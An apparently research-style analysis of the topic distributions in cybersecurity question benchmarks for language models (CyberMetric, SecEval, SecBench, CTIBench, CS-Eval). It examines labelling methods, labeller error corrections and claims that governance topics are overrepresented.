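Standards are easy to find. Tihanyi and colleagues say that anyone can find their sources through an internet search, and SecEval uses textbooks chosen for their open licences. This is good evidence that question writers prefer free material, but that preference doesn't explain a shortage of questions about attacks, because security researchers also publish a lot about attacks for free.

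Standards also change slowly. *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024), a test for industrial control systems, uses CWE rather than a list of newly discovered vulnerabilities for questions that models must answer from memory, partly because CWE is updated less often. But standards can go out of date, as the NIST password advice shows. Some of CyberMetric's sources were up to ten years old, and its reviewers had to remove or correct outdated questions. The answer to one, about the most widely used web server, had changed from Apache to Nginx since the source was published.

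Standards are mostly prose, which suits the way these question sets are made. CyberMetric discarded the images from its source documents and later removed questions that mentioned a figure or table the model couldn't see. This takes little away from a policy document, but it may remove the screenshots that explain a guide to malware analysis.

A multiple-choice question needs one answer that its writer can defend, and a standard can supply one. Experts may disagree about what makes a good password, but anyone can look up what NIST recommends. For example, one CyberMetric question is "Which document provides the recommendation for elliptic curve cryptography?"

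The filters probably favour questions that restate a definition. SecEval gave GPT-4 each question with its source text and dropped the question if GPT-4's answer differed from the original one. Definition questions should pass this check easily, while questions that call for judgement should fail more often. This is an inference, because none of the five teams reports how many questions it rejected from each topic.

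### Why exploitation and reverse engineering are scarce

Questions about exploitation often depend on context. Whether an attack on a memory flaw works may depend on the processor, the operating system version and the protections the compiler added. A question that omits these details may have several right answers or none, but including them makes it long. SecEval used GPT-4 to find questions that didn't make sense on their own, then revised or discarded them. The filter is documented, but its effect on exploitation questions is again an inference.

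Test makers can supply the context if they pay for expert time. The tasks in *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), for example, come from real threat-intelligence work, and security researchers provided the answers.

Reverse engineering is also hard to cover because it works on compiled programs. A short extract of machine instructions fits in a question, but a whole program doesn't, and much of the skill lies in finding the part that matters. Tolboom's textbook has labs in which students analyse malware and exploit a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program. The multiple-choice format allows questions about what Log4j does or why the flaw was dangerous, but it doesn't let the model carry out the attack.

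The evidence that attack material dates quickly is mixed. Alam and colleagues found that models generally did better on questions from CWE than on questions from ATT&CK, and they attribute this to ATT&CK's more frequent changes. But many of the ATT&CK questions ask which malware or hacking group uses a particular method, and such details are hard to remember however old they are. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) describes a newer set, AthenaBench, whose tasks are continually updated from live databases, which suggests its makers consider ageing a problem.

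Old questions still get used. *MiST* (2026), a paper on training models for security work, lists SecEval, from 2023, among its tests. ATT&CK is also the largest source of questions in CTIBench even though it changes often, so the worry that questions will go out of date can't have deterred Alam and colleagues much. That worry also applies to some attack topics more than others. Instructions for exploiting one version of a product soon go out of date, but the basics of reading machine code have changed little in decades.

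The idea that language models refuse to write questions about attacks has the least support. It is plausible because companies train their models to turn down some requests for help with hacking, but Tihanyi and colleagues report no refusals by GPT-3.5, and their set includes 1,000 questions on penetration testing. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also wrote questions from ATT&CK for SecEval and CTIBench. Refusals might still limit more detailed questions, since describing a known attack method is much milder than explaining how to build a working exploit.

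The choice of sources may matter more than any of these obstacles. At CyberMetric's rate, an 800-page reverse engineering manual with 500 tokens per page would yield about 500 questions before filtering. Some would fail the checks for context or a single right answer, but even half would be enough for a usable score on the subject.

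## How questions are assigned to domains

To assign questions to domains, a person or a language model compares each question with the taxonomy's categories and labels it with one or more domains, such as cryptography. People can label a few hundred questions by hand, but test makers mostly use language models for thousands. The number of questions labelled with each domain then becomes the set's published topic mix, which includes any labelling errors.

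One SecBench question asks how email encryption helps an organisation follow regulations and protect data, and which encryption methods are common. It could reasonably go under data security, regulation or cryptography, but SecBench puts it only under Data Security. Under the rules IBM used for CyberPal 2.0, the same question could count towards all three.

### One label or several

Jing and colleagues had GPT-4 label the SecBench questions. They gave it each question with its options and correct answer, and asked it to choose one of the nine SecBench domains or "Others" and give a reason. They admit that a question may fit several overlapping domains, but they kept only the most closely related one.

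The prompt GPT-4 uses to label SecBench questions names the domains but doesn't define them. Its detailed criteria are all for a separate task, deciding whether a question tests memory or reasoning. For domains, GPT-4 gets only three worked examples. One of them, about an older encryption method called triple DES, is labeled Data Security because SecBench has no cryptography domain. Finding out how much cryptography SecBench contains would require labeling the questions again.

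Jing and colleagues checked a random "mini-batch" of the labels by hand and concluded that GPT-4 could do the labeling. They don't give the batch's size or the share of correct labels. They don't say what happened to any questions GPT-4 put under "Others", a category missing from the published counts.

Levi and colleagues, at IBM, used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, to categorize questions. Their prompt lists ten categories with a few subtopics for each. Given a question and its answer options, the model must answer yes or no for every category and briefly explain each answer. Each question therefore requires ten separate decisions, any of which can be wrong.

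IBM's prompt doesn't specify how central a topic must be for a question to be assigned to it. If a question about a banking app mentions in passing that the app encrypts its connection, a strict labeller would put it under application security only. A more generous labeller would also put it under cryptography, since cryptography's subtopics include "Secure Protocols and Encryption Practices" and nothing in the prompt rules out the second label.

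Giving each question a single label fits the weighted-average formula for the overall score. Allowing several labels is better for judging coverage, because a question then counts towards every domain it tests. Researchers can still make multi-label shares add up to 100% by splitting each question between its domains, so that one with two labels counts as half a question in each.

### What Cisco discloses

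Weerawardhena and colleagues, at Cisco, say much less about how they labelled the tests. They say they analysed the topics using their own taxonomy, and they publish the taxonomy and a chart of the results. They don't say whether a person or a model assigned the labels, whether a question could have several, or how accurate they were.

Cisco's report describes in detail how the company sorted its training data. First, a program searched prompts for 795 security keywords and for patterns such as the ID numbers of known vulnerabilities. Then a version of ModernBERT, a small language model that Cisco had trained for this task, sorted prompts into Cisco's categories. Cisco may have used the same model to produce the chart of test topics, but the report describes it only for training data.

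The training-data work still shows how labelling goes wrong. Weerawardhena and colleagues found that 17 of their keywords, including "policy", "secure" and "sandbox", caught many prompts unrelated to security. In OpenOrca, a collection of 4.2 million prompts, keywords alone flagged 37,451. The estimate after both stages was 8,555, less than a quarter as many.

Cisco's report is also inconsistent about cloud security. The main text lists it as underrepresented, while the chart caption seems to list it as overrepresented. One of these is presumably a mistake, but the inconsistency makes the report a weak source on whether the tests cover cloud security too little.

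### Fourteen cryptography questions or 569

*SecEval* lists 14 of its 2,126 questions as cryptography, or 0.7%. IBM's labeller found 569 cryptography questions in the same set, or 27%, about 40 times as many.

SecEval also allows several labels per question, so the number of labels allowed can't explain the gap. Its questions have 3,979 topic labels, an average of 1.87 each. IBM's labeller gave the same questions 4,396 labels, or 2.07 each. The averages are fairly close, but the labels are distributed differently across topics.

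Levi and colleagues checked their labeller against SecEval's own topics, and their validation table gives 100% alignment for cryptography. That is hard to square with 555 extra questions. The likely explanation is that they looked only at questions SecEval had already labelled as cryptography, and worked out how many of those their labeller had also marked. If so, the full comparison would look like this:

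| | IBM: cryptography | IBM: not cryptography | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SecEval: cryptography** | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| **SecEval: not cryptography** | 555 | 1,557 | 2,112 |
| **Total** | 569 | 1,557 | 2,126 |

The 100% would come from the first row alone, where the two sides agree on all 14 questions. It would leave out the 555 questions in the second row, which only IBM's labeller marked as cryptography. A labeller that marked every question as cryptography would also score 100% on this measure. Over all 2,126 questions, the two sides agree on 74%. Of the 569 questions that IBM's labeller marked as cryptography, SecEval gives the same label to 14, or 2.5%.

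This reading may be wrong, because Levi and colleagues never define "aligned". Their figure for memory safety is 99.9%, which can't be the share of SecEval's 48 questions on that topic that were aligned. Missing one question would lower that share to 97.9%. The table may use another measure or contain a mistake. But any measure that counted the 555 extra labels as disagreements would be below 100%, so the table can't show that IBM's cryptography count is right.

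SecEval's count isn't reliable either. One question asks why one way of encrypting data in blocks can run in parallel and another can't. This is textbook cryptography, but the question has no topic label in the published data. A question about an algorithm that generates random bits for cryptographic use is labeled only Web Security, and one about FileVault, Apple's disk encryption, is labeled only System Security. SecEval doesn't say who or what assigned the topics.

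Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. IBM's category includes key management and secure protocols, and SecEval's Apple, Android and Windows sources contain a lot of material on how devices store keys. The number of questions mainly about cryptography is probably well above 14 and well below 569, but confirming that would require reading the questions.

The labels also affect what people conclude about models. GPT-4 Turbo's lowest topic score on SecEval is 64.3%, for cryptography, or nine right answers out of 14. That score excludes the model's answers to the questions on FileVault and block encryption.

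Even if everyone accepted IBM's count of 569, they could report it as either 27% of the questions or 13% of the labels, because most questions have more than one label. A published share from a multi-label count means little unless it is clear whether the total is questions or labels.

### Why small domains suffer most

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a labeller handles a domain. Sensitivity is the share of questions in the domain that the labeller assigns to it. Specificity is the share of questions outside the domain that the labeller leaves out.

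Suppose a set has 10,000 questions, of which 200 (2%) are about reverse engineering, and a labeller has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It correctly labels 180 of the 200 reverse-engineering questions, but also wrongly gives that label to 490 (5%) of the other 9,800. The labelled share is therefore 670 questions, or 6.7%, more than three times the true share. Nearly three-quarters of those 670 questions are about something else.

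The same labeller does much better on a large domain:

| True share | Labeller's figure | Wrong questions among those it labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7% | 73% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 11% |

Nearly all the questions in a set fall outside a small domain and could be added to it by mistake, while only the few inside it could be missed. At 30%, the two kinds of error happen to almost cancel out. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on using language models to measure how common rule-breaking content is, gives a more extreme case. If only 0.1% of items break the rules, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will make rule-breaking look almost twice as common as it is.

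A formula from epidemiology can correct for this. Doctors have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. If π is the true share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the labeller's figure p will on average be:

p = Se · π + (1 − Sp) · (1 − π)

The first term is the questions it rightly includes, and the second is those it wrongly includes. Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) derives in the same way:

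π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the reverse-engineering example, this is (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2%. The correction may barely matter for common categories. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, applied it to a classifier that had flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, which raised the estimate to 26.5%.

The formula also helps explain the discrepancy in SecEval's cryptography counts. If IBM's labeller had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity for cryptography, correcting for its errors would lower its figure only from 27% to about 26%. To get 569 from a true count of 14, it would have to wrongly flag 26% of the questions that aren't about cryptography. That seems like too many mistakes for a capable model, which is another reason to think that the two counts use different definitions of cryptography.

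### What the correction needs

The correction requires both error rates, including a very precise estimate of specificity for small domains. In the reverse-engineering example, the corrected share would be 0.8% instead of 2% if the specificity were 94%, and 3.1% if it were 96%. Estimating a specificity of about 95% to within one percentage point would require checking around 1,800 questions from outside the domain by hand.

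Real checks are usually much smaller. *Agent Skills in the Wild* estimated specificity from 137 harmless add-ons, which leaves a margin of about four percentage points either way. That margin is tolerable for an estimated share of 26%, but it makes an estimate of 2% useless. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* warns that the formula can even give a negative share, as it does if the estimated false positive rate is 5% but the labeller flags only 4% of all questions.

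The error rates also have to come from questions similar to those being classified. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar. People had checked 164 pairs, and the correction assumes that the model's error rates were the same across all 65,704. An error rate measured on CyberMetric's textbook-style questions may not hold for CTIBench, where many questions are about named hacking groups, so it would be safer to check a random sample from each set.

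None of the published labels for security tests comes with both error rates. IBM's validation table, if the likely reading is right, gives something like sensitivity but no specificity, so nobody can use it to correct the count of 569. SecBench gives neither rate. About 4.8% of its multiple-choice questions, or some 2,150, are labeled cloud security. If GPT-4 wrongly gave that label to 2% of the questions from other domains, about 850 of the 2,150, or 40%, would be mislabeled.

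For a small domain, reading every question the labeller puts there would be more practical. One person could read 670 questions in a few days and remove the wrong ones. They would also need to read a sample of the questions it put elsewhere to estimate how many it missed. This takes less work than measuring specificity to within a point, and it produces a list that other people can check.

Wrongly added labels make rare topics look better covered than they are. If reverse engineering still had very few questions under a generous multi-label count, that would be good evidence of a real shortage, provided the taxonomy had a heading for it.

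### Sorting text by CyBOK

SecBench, SecEval, Cisco and IBM each used their own list of categories. Sorting questions by CyBOK would make their counts easier to compare, but CyBOK's finer divisions make labelling harder, since each knowledge area divides into topics and then into smaller entries.

Rashid and colleagues wrote the official guidance on matching course and certification material to CyBOK. It starts with a key word or phrase:

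1. Look the phrase up in an index that points to the relevant knowledge area. If it isn't there, use a table of short descriptions to choose an area.
2. Search that area's "knowledge tree", a branching outline of its contents, for the topic that fits. The wording doesn't have to match.
3. If nothing in the tree fits, read the full text of the area.

When Rashid and colleagues used this method on CISSP, they allowed five results: a phrase could match a specific entry, match only a general concept, be outside CyBOK's scope, be too broad to place, or be relevant to security but missing from CyBOK. The last three would also be useful for question sets, because a question wouldn't have to go in a category where it doesn't belong. SecBench's prompt has a single "Others" category for all such cases.

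The guidance is for people who know the subject, and two researchers would need a long time to work through thousands of questions this way. *CyBOKClaw* (Aung and Togbe, 2026) describes a program that does part of the work. It takes a phrase from a course outline, spells out abbreviations, and scores CyBOK's entries by how well their words match the phrase. Hand-written rules then raise or lower some scores, and the program shows the five highest-scoring entries to an expert, who makes the final choice.

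Aung and Togbe developed the program on 271 phrases from eight courses, including ones at Harvard, MIT and Oxford. They then tested it on 100 phrases from three courses at their own university, Derby.

| | Development phrases | Test phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reference entry among the five | 64.73% | 81.19% |
| At least one entry the expert accepted | 91.88% | 98.00% |

The higher figures in the second row show how often several CyBOK entries are defensible. For "Secure sockets layer", an older method of encrypting web connections, the program's first suggestion was an entry on transport-layer security under Network Security. The expert accepted it as the closest fit, though it wasn't the reference answer. In IBM's list, the same phrase would fit most naturally under cryptography.

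The results are promising for a tool that helps experts, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the 98% figure. One expert judged all the suggestions. Aung and Togbe wrote the reference answers for all three test courses themselves, and they didn't compare the program with a simpler search. The numbers also contain a small inconsistency, since 81.19% can't be a share of 100 phrases, though it fits 82 out of 101.

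A topic count needs a final label for each question, so having a good answer somewhere among five suggestions isn't enough. Aung and Togbe don't report how often the program's first suggestion was right. They also used short phrases from course outlines, while a test question may have a long scenario and four options that each mention a different subject. Someone would have to test the program on real exam questions before using it to measure a question set's topic mix.

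## What the published counts show

Governance makes up a large part of CyberMetric, SecBench and a set of CISSP practice questions. It makes up much less of CTIBench, and CS-Eval has no category for it. Comparing the sets requires a few measures because their categories and counting methods differ.

### Three measures

Coverage can be measured as the share of a taxonomy's domains that have at least 100 questions. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way for a model whose true accuracy is 80%.

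The measure of balance from the first section, half the sum of the absolute differences in shares, is called the total variation distance. It can compare two question sets with each other as well as a set with a target:

D = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ and qₖ are the shares of domain k in the two sets. A distance of 0 means the mixes are identical, and 1 means the sets share no domains.

The effective number of domains measures how widely a set spreads its questions:

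N = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

The negated sum is the entropy of the mix, a standard measure of spread. Ten equal domains give an effective number of 10. Two domains with 90% and 10% of the questions give 1.4, because the set is mostly about one subject. The effective number doesn't depend on which domain is large, so a set mostly about cryptography could score the same as one mostly about governance.

The distance and the effective number both require shares that add up to 100%, which for multi-label counts means each domain's share of the labels.

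### CyberMetric's seven groups

Tihanyi and colleagues give these totals for the full version of CyberMetric:

| Group | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NIST guidelines / RFC documents | 2,000 | 20% |
| Information security / information governance | 1,500 | 15% |
| Compliance / disaster recovery | 1,500 | 15% |
| Cloud security / identity management | 1,500 | 15% |
| Cryptography | 1,500 | 15% |
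| Network security / IoT security | 1,000 | 10% |
| Penetration testing / ethical hacking | 1,000 | 10% |

The governance and compliance groups make up 30% of the set. Some of those questions are about disaster recovery or security in general, so the true share of governance could be lower. It could also be higher, because the NIST and RFC group probably mixes management advice with technical standards. If every question in that group were about governance, the total would be 50%.

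The groups don't quite match the nine domains that Tihanyi and colleagues list in their introduction. That list includes wireless security, which has no group of its own, and leaves out information governance, which has one.

Levi and colleagues at IBM labelled the 2,000-question version separately, which allows a rough check of the makers' count of the full set. They found cryptography in 19% of the questions, compared with the makers' 15%, and governance in 36%, compared with 30% for the makers' two governance groups. The counts agree fairly well, given the different versions and categories.

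The check is less favourable for the group on cloud security and identity management, which seems to be mostly about identity, with roughly one cloud question in eight. IBM's labeller found 253 questions on identity and only 37 on cloud security. Together these make at most 290 questions, or 14.5% of the set, which is very close to the group's 15%. If the full set is similar, it has about 185 cloud questions, far fewer than the name of this 1,500-question group suggests.

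### 36% or 24%

Like SecEval's cryptography share, the governance share of CyberMetric-2000 depends on the denominator. IBM's labeller gave 722 of the 2,000 questions a governance label, which is 36% of the questions but 24% of the 2,975 labels it assigned.

If the labels were split evenly, each of IBM's ten categories would have 10% of them. The 24% is the figure to compare with that 10%, because only shares of labels add up to 100%.

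Counting labels instead of questions also affects comparisons between sets. By IBM's count, governance appears in 33% of SecEval's questions, almost as large a share as in CyberMetric. It makes up only 16% of SecEval's labels, because the labeller gave SecEval's questions more labels each.

### IBM's count of nine tests

Levi and colleagues published counts for all nine tests they used on their models. Besides CyberMetric and SecEval, they used two parts of CTIBench: the multiple-choice questions and the task of matching known vulnerabilities to the weaknesses behind them. They took the other five from a collection that Levi and other IBM researchers had introduced earlier:

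- CISSP practice questions come from study material for the exam.
- Adversarial CTI asks about entries in the ATT&CK catalogue of attack methods, with wrong options chosen to be as confusing as possible for a model. CTI stands for cyber threat intelligence.
- Detection and mitigation asks how to spot or counter a given attack or weakness.
- Relationship prediction shows two entries from security catalogues, along with an argument that they are related and an argument that they aren't. The model has to pick the right one.
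- Weakness impact asks which of eight technical consequences, such as letting an attacker read data, a programming weakness can have.

The table gives each category's share of the labels, in per cent.

| Test | Governance | Network | Application | Cloud | Identity | Operations | Threats and response | Cryptography | Human risk | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISSP practice | 34 | 14 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
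| CyberMetric-2000 | 24 | 19 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| SecEval | 16 | 14 | 25 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 2 | <1 |
| CTIBench, multiple-choice | 9 | 12 | 22 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 33 | 3 | 1 | <1 |
| Relationship prediction | 14 | 10 | 35 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Detection and mitigation | 12 | 12 | 29 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 2 | 1 | <1 |
| Weakness impact | 12 | 2 | 62 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
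| Adversarial CTI | 3 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 57 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| CTIBench, vulnerability matching | 3 | 1 | 70 | <1 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 2 | <1 | 0 |
| All nine | 13 | 11 | 29 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Cloud security has 334 of the 19,716 labels, or 1.7%, the smallest share of any named category. No test gives it more than about 4%.

The cryptography figures may be unreliable, because SecEval's own count for that topic is about one-fortieth of IBM's. Labelling mistakes can also distort small shares the most, such as those for cloud security.

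### How far apart the sets are

CyberMetric-2000 and CTIBench's multiple-choice questions are both supposed to test security knowledge, and developers often report them side by side. Their mixes are very different:

| Category | CyberMetric-2000 | CTIBench | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 24.3% | 9.4% | 14.8 |
| Network | 18.9% | 12.1% | 6.9 |
| Application | 8.4% | 21.9% | 13.5 |
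| Cloud | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.9 |
| Identity | 8.5% | 7.4% | 1.1 |
| Operations | 6.1% | 9.9% | 3.7 |
| Threats and response | 10.2% | 32.9% | 22.7 |
| Cryptography | 12.5% | 2.6% | 9.9 |
| Human risk | 5.8% | 1.5% | 4.3 |
| Other | 4.0% | 0.3% | 3.7 |

The differences add up to about 82 percentage points, and half of that gives a distance of 0.41. This means 41% of CyberMetric's labels would have to move to other categories to match CTIBench's mix. More than half of those would go to threats and response, and most of the rest to application security.

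The same calculation for the other pairs of knowledge tests gives:

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| CyberMetric-2000 and CISSP practice | 0.15 |
| CyberMetric-2000 and SecEval | 0.22 |
| SecEval and CTIBench | 0.28 |
| SecEval and CISSP practice | 0.31 |
| CyberMetric-2000 and CTIBench | 0.41 |
| CISSP practice and CTIBench | 0.44 |

CyberMetric is closer to the CISSP practice questions than to any other set here. That fits how it was made, since its questions draw heavily on standards and people with certifications such as CISSP checked them. CTIBench differs from the other sets because most of its questions come from catalogues of attacks and weaknesses.

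These distances depend on how accurate the labels are. The same model labelled every set with the same instructions, which makes the comparison fairer than one between the makers' own counts. But if the model mislabels one set's style of question more often than another's, part of the distance between them will come from labelling errors.

### SecEval by its own topics

SecEval also publishes its own topic counts. A question can have several topics, so the shares add up to far more than 100%.

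| Topic | Questions | Share of the 2,126 questions |
|---|---|---|
| System security | 1,065 | 50% |
| Application security | 808 | 38% |
| Web security | 773 | 36% |
| Penetration testing | 475 | 22% |
| Vulnerability | 334 | 16% |
| Software security | 232 | 11% |
| Network security | 230 | 11% |
| Memory safety | 48 | 2% |
| Cryptography | 14 | 0.7% |

Half of SecEval's questions involve system security, as one would expect from a set that uses manuals for Apple, Android and Windows. More than a fifth are labelled penetration testing. The material for that topic is ATT&CK and D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences, so questions with this label are not necessarily about attacks or how to carry out a penetration test.

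SecEval's own counts have no governance topic among their nine, but IBM's counts put 706 of the set's questions under governance. IBM's figure matters for the governance charge, and this section returns to it later.

### Counts hidden in the scores

SecBench and CS-Eval publish far fewer figures on their topic mix. Jing and colleagues describe the spread of SecBench's multiple-choice questions across nine domains as "generally even", but give shares for only the three smallest: identity and access control (5.5%), cloud security (4.8%), and fundamental software and hardware technology (2.1%). They show the other six in a chart.

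The weighted-average formula makes it possible to work out the missing shares. Jing and colleagues publish overall and domain scores for 16 models, so each model supplies an equation with the same unknown shares. Fitting the six unknown shares to 14 of the models gives this mix:

| SecBench domain | Share of multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|
| Security management | 17.0% |
| Application security | 15.9% |
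| Network and infrastructure security | 14.7% |
| Security standards and regulations | 14.4% |
| Endpoint and host security | 14.0% |
| Data security | 11.6% |
| Identity and access control | 5.5% |
| Cloud security | 4.8% |
| Fundamental software and hardware technology | 2.1% |

These shares reproduce the overall scores of all 14 models to within 0.01 points, and do the same for o1-mini, an OpenAI model left out of the fit. The only exception is o1-preview, where they are off by 0.04 points. The estimates should therefore be right to within about half a percentage point, although any mistakes GPT-4 made in labelling the questions would carry over into them.

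The questions are spread fairly evenly across the six larger domains. But two of these, "security management" and "security standards and regulations", are about governance, and together they hold 31% of the questions, or about 14,000. One security management question, for example, describes an organisation that shuts down a risky file-transfer service and asks whether this counts as reducing, avoiding, transferring or accepting the risk.

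*CS-Eval* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) sorts its 4,369 Chinese and English questions into 11 categories and 42 subcategories but doesn't give the number of questions in each. An even split would put about 104 in each subcategory, just enough for a usable score, so any unevenness would leave some subcategories with too few.

Readers can work out the category sizes from the scores in this case too, and more simply. A score is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions, so a few scores in the same category usually fit only one size. On AI and cybersecurity, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored 86.63% and GPT-4o scored 89.60%, which correspond to 175 and 181 right answers out of 202.

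| CS-Eval category | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability management and penetration testing | 618 | 14.1% |
| Infrastructure security | 601 | 13.8% |
| Threat detection and prevention | 542 | 12.4% |
| Access control and identity management | 522 | 11.9% |
| Data security and privacy protection | 504 | 11.5% |
| Supply chain security | 301 | 6.9% |
| Business continuity and emergency response | 300 | 6.9% |
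| System security and software security fundamentals | 300 | 6.9% |
| Cryptography and key management | 274 | 6.3% |
| Secure architecture design | 205 | 4.7% |
| AI and cybersecurity | 202 | 4.6% |

The 11 sizes add up to exactly 4,369. They also reproduce Qwen2-72B-Instruct's overall score of 86.82%, so they are almost certainly right.

The CS-Eval project page (2024) lists no category for governance, compliance or regulation, though some such questions may fall under data security and privacy or under business continuity. Yu and colleagues based their design on the session topics of four leading academic security conferences, industry practice and other tests. Governance may lack a category because academic security research is mostly technical.

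### Coverage and spread compared

The table below shows the coverage measure and the effective number for six question sets. IBM's "Other" category counts towards the effective number but not towards coverage, because a model's score on "Other" isn't useful.

| Set | Categories | Domains with at least 100 questions | Effective number of domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-Eval | Its own | 11 of 11 | 10.2 of 11 |
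| SecBench | Its own | 9 of 9 | 7.9 of 9 |
| CyberMetric-2000 | IBM's | 8 of 9 | 8.1 of 10 |
| SecEval | IBM's | 8 of 9 | 7.6 of 10 |
| CTIBench, multiple-choice | IBM's | 7 of 9 | 6.4 of 10 |
| CISSP practice | IBM's | 1 of 9 | 7.2 of 10 |

CyberMetric has the most even spread of the four sets that IBM labelled, though governance is its largest category. Its only gap in coverage is cloud security. The CISSP practice questions are spread more widely than CTIBench's, but their coverage is poor because the set is so small that only governance has at least 100 questions.

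Question sets tend to cover their own categories well, because their makers chose those categories with the questions in mind. A count by CS-Eval's own categories, for example, can't show a gap in governance if governance isn't one of them. SecEval is an exception, covering only seven of nine domains when measured by its own topics, because so few of its questions are listed under memory safety and cryptography.

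Coverage also depends on the threshold. A margin of 5 points would require about 250 questions per domain. CyberMetric-2000 and CTIBench would then cover six of IBM's nine named categories, and SecEval would cover seven. SecBench, with nearly 45,000 multiple-choice questions, would still cover all nine of its own domains, since the smallest has more than 900 questions.

### Is governance overweight?

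The charge that cyber question sets have too much governance can now be checked set by set.

| Set | Share of questions | Share of labels | Governance compared with other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISSP practice | 52% | 34% | Largest |
| CyberMetric-2000 | 36% | 24% | Largest |
| SecEval | 33% | 16% | Second, after application security |
| SecBench | 31% | 31% | Two of nine domains, including the largest |
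| CTIBench, multiple-choice | About 16% | 9% | Fifth |
| CS-Eval | No category | No category | No category |

Levi and colleagues don't give the number of CISSP practice questions, but their models' scores fit a set of 198. The 52% is 102 of those.

IBM's labeller probably labelled too many questions as governance, so its figures are better for ranking the sets than for judging the size of the problem. It put 404 of CTIBench's questions under governance, but the CTIBench paper counts only 32 that came from standards and frameworks. The labeller's instructions would allow a question on how to counter an attack to count as governance if its answer options mentioned a policy. SecEval's 706 governance questions are also doubtful, because the set draws mainly on technical manuals, textbooks and catalogues. IBM's governance category includes "Security Policies & Architecture", so a technical question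 about the rules a web browser enforces could easily seem to fit.

The case against CyberMetric also rests on evidence besides IBM's. In Tihanyi and colleagues' own grouping, governance and compliance make up about 30% of the questions, and they had no reason to exaggerate that share. SecBench's 31% is arguably stronger evidence, because GPT-4 could give each question only one label, so a question that merely mentioned a regulation would usually have received a different one.

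CTIBench does not focus too heavily on governance. Its largest categories are threats and response (33% of labels) and application security (22%). If anything, it covers governance too little to test general security knowledge, though it was not designed for that.

SecEval's governance share is harder to judge. It is probably well below 33% of questions, but finding out how far below would require reading a sample of the 706.

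Whether 24% or 31% is too much governance depends on the target. Both shares are above the 10% that an even split across IBM's categories would give, but an equal split by work role in the NICE Framework would put about 40% of the questions under oversight and governance, and by that standard even CyberMetric has too few. For a test of attack capability, almost any governance questions are too many. Between a quarter and a third of the content in several of the largest general sets is about governance, which suits a test of management knowledge much better than a test of technical skill.

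### The practice questions and the real exam

The CISSP practice questions are one of the few question sets that can be compared with an official target, because ISC2 publishes weights for the exam's eight domains. Only four of those domains have a reasonably close counterpart in IBM's list.

| Exam domain | Official weight | IBM's nearest category | Share of labels | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
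| Security and Risk Management | 16% | Governance, risk and compliance | 34% | 52% |
| Communication and Network Security | 13% | Network, infrastructure and endpoint | 14% | 21% |
| Identity and Access Management | 13% | Identity, access and zero trust | 9% | 13% |
| Software Development Security | 10% | Application and software | 5% | 8% |

Governance makes up between 16% and 38% of the exam, or a little more if disaster planning counts. The lower figure leaves out governance questions that appear under other headings, including Asset Security and Security Assessment and Testing. The higher figure includes every question in those two domains, though not all of them are about governance. Governance's share of the practice set's labels is two or three times the lower figure and slightly below the higher one.

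The practice set may therefore have more governance than the exam, but the counts don't prove it. Identity matches its exam weight exactly as a share of questions, but is four points too low as a share of labels. ISC2's weights are closer to shares of questions if each exam question belongs to one domain, but they also add up to 100%, as shares of labels do. Sorting the 198 questions into ISC2's own domains would settle the matter, and would take someone who knows the exam about a day.

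IBM counted no cloud questions in the practice set, so a developer who used it as the main test of a security assistant would learn nothing about the model's knowledge of cloud security.

### "Skewed" or "aligned"

Readers can use IBM's counts to check opposite verdicts from two teams that looked at CyberMetric, SecEval and CTIBench. Weerawardhena and colleagues, at Cisco, call the mix of topics in common security tests skewed, while Levi and colleagues say the mix in theirs is "closely aligned with organizational security priorities".

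Cisco published a chart without counts, but IBM's counts largely support Cisco's description. Application security accounts for 29% of the labels across IBM's nine tests, security operations for 8% and cloud security for less than 2%. Weerawardhena and colleagues say application security is especially common in the CTIBench tasks. IBM's figures support this, since the vulnerability-matching task alone supplies more than a third of all the application security labels.

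Levi and colleagues also say that their tests concentrate on application security, identity management, security operations, and intelligence about threats and the response to them. IBM's counts only partly support this. The four categories that cover these areas have 65% of the labels, but most of those labels are for either application security or threats and response. Operations and identity have about 8% each, less than governance or network security, so they don't seem to have been a particular focus.

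The choice of tests also explains some of the disagreement. Cisco judged tests already in common use. Five of IBM's nine tests come from its own researchers' earlier collection, and four of those five deal with attacks and weaknesses. Levi and colleagues wanted a model for investigating threats and chose tests to suit that purpose. Their claim is reasonable as a description of what they set out to measure, but it is not evidence that published question sets in general match what organisations need.

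IBM's counts also help resolve the contradiction in Cisco's report over cloud security. The main text, which calls the topic underrepresented, is very probably right. IBM's cloud category came last among the named categories even though it includes identity and access management, which should have raised its count. Cloud's share is 1.7% when the labels from the nine tests are pooled and 1.4% when each test is weighted equally. In SecBench, cloud's share is higher, at 4.8%, but still the second smallest.

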